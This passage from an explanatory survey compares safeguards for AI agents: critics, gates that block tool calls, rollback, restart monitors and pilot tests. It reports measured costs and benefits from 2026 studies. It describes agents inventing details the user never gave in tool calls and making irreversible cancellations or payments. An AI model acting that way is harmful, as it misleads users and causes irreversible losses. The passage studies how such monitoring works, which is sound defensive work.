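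The critic also predicted the outcome of the whole run rather than whether one action was wrong. A run can fail after a correct lookup, and undoing the lookup doesn't help. A gate can also identify the specific error, whereas the critic's standard warning was only an instruction to reconsider.

As with Agarwal and Jain's reminders, specific feedback helps much more than a generic message. *RIPPLE* (2026) restarted coding runs from the same point with different comments. Compared with no comment, a specific diagnosis raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, and a generic comment of similar length raised it by 2.2. A comment that pointed in the wrong direction lowered the rate by 14.2 points and caused more previously passing tests to fail. A gate that gives misleading feedback could therefore do more damage than one that gives vague feedback.

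Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested something closer to a gate. Their critic blocked tool calls that contained details the user had never given, such as an invented date. They compared a general error message with one that named the invented detail:

| | No blocking | General message | Detail named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations completed successfully | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
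| Required details in executed calls | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Correct calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Recovered after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |

Both versions used the same detector, so the drop in false blocks must come from what the agent did after reading the message. With the general message, the agent often guessed again instead of asking the user. The agents were small models. The critic works inside the model, so a developer could not add it to a rented model.

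Gates on writes can still do harm. One of Reddy and colleagues' rules was nearly always wrong, and two of the six agents in JevAct's airline comparison did worse with JevAct than without it. But a gate that lowers the success rate can still be the better choice, because the formula for Δ gives all failures equal weight. A customer can ask again if the gate wrongly blocks a valid cancellation, whereas a forbidden cancellation may be irreversible.

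*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) includes this difference in its accounting. Let V be the value of a correct completion and L the loss from a wrong one that passes as finished. If a safeguard changes the success rate by ΔP, reduces such wrong completions by ΔF and adds a cost of ΔC, its net value per task is

$$V\,\Delta P+L\,\Delta F-\Delta C$$

The gate described earlier lowered a strong agent's success rate by 1.5 percentage points. If it also prevented wrong cancellations in 3% of tasks, then, ignoring its running cost, it would be worth using when the harm from a wrong cancellation was more than half the value of a correct completion.

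### Stronger agents leave less to recover

As agents improve, any safeguard has fewer failures to correct and more successes to disrupt, so false blocks matter more. The recovery rate may also fall if the remaining failures are the hard ones.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in coding. Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed agents' work on SWE-bench Verified and sent corrections during the run. Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 48.2% of the tasks alone, gained 4.2 points. Gemma4-31B started at 62.2% and gained 0.8, while Qwen3.6-27B started at 66.6% and lost 3.2. The test had only 100 tasks, so the loss could be due to chance, but the results fall in the order the formula predicts.

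Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in recorded desktop and web tasks, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took at most two steps, and half of those on web tasks took at most three. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

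This supports leaving an agent alone when it opens the wrong page or types into the wrong field, but it is a much weaker reason to let a doubtful payment through, because the agent may be unable to reverse the payment two steps later. Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so they could not measure whether intervening would have worked better than waiting.

### Restarting or choosing between finished runs

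A developer can also let the agent finish, run it again and keep the better result. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the most that this could achieve on HotPotQA and compared it with rollback guided by perfect failure prediction:

| Agent | Alone | Rollback, perfect prediction | Better of two runs, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
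| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

A second run can't damage the first, and for all three agents it turned more failures into successes than rollback did. But it helps only if the better run is then chosen. When the critic chose, it was right on seven of 11 disputed tasks for GLM and two of eight for Qwen. These results are not encouraging, though there are too few tasks to judge the critic.

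Like pass@k, this approach suits code repair better than live bookings, where both runs would change the database before anyone could choose between them.

Wang and colleagues tested a compromise for coding agents. A small monitor stops a run that looks likely to fail, and the same model starts afresh. The new run can inspect the old run's edits and apply or ignore them. For Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor stopped about 68% of the runs that would have failed and 25% of those that would have succeeded. These are the outcomes for the stopped runs:

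| Restart | Failing runs rescued | Good runs lost | Overall r | Overall d | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 20.2% | 27.5% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.2 points |
| With the earlier edits | 28.9% | 8.8% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5.2 points |

Each overall rate is the share of runs stopped multiplied by the share rescued or lost. With p = 0.334, the formula gives gains of almost zero and about 5 points, close to the measured ones. The alarms were identical, so the whole difference comes from what the harness did after them. Keeping the edits also increased token use more, by 43.8% compared with 18.2% for starting from scratch.

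### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot before deployment. The developer runs 50 to 100 representative tasks with and without the safeguard, estimates p, r and d, and switches the safeguard on only if p exceeds the threshold by a safe margin. Within a single pilot, this is the same as checking that recoveries outnumber disruptions. The separate rates are useful mainly for predicting what happens if the failure rate changes.

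The paper's own pilot is too small to make such a prediction with much certainty. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, in which 16 of 134 failures were recovered and 9 of 16 successes were disrupted. Even if all the runs were independent, the true disruption rate could plausibly be from 33% to 77%. If the safeguard had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 recoveries to 9 disruptions would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

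The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the effect on ALFWorld, but not its size. The agent succeeded 10.7% of the time in the pilot and 5.8% in the full test of 202 tasks. At the full test's higher failure rate, the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the variant. The paper gives no evidence that rates measured on one kind of task apply to another.

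A 50-task pilot can detect a large loss. With MiniMax's losses on HotPotQA, it would contain about 15 disruptions and two recoveries, an imbalance that chance alone would rarely produce. But if a gate rescued 5% of all tasks and spoiled 2%, a developer would need roughly 600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gain.

No replication of the full experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026. The study by Xiao and colleagues is the closest independent test, and its method would also improve a pilot for gates. In a test environment, a developer could save the state just before each flagged write, then continue from it several times with the block and several times without. Comparing the two sets of runs would separate the gate's effect from the agent's ordinary variation.
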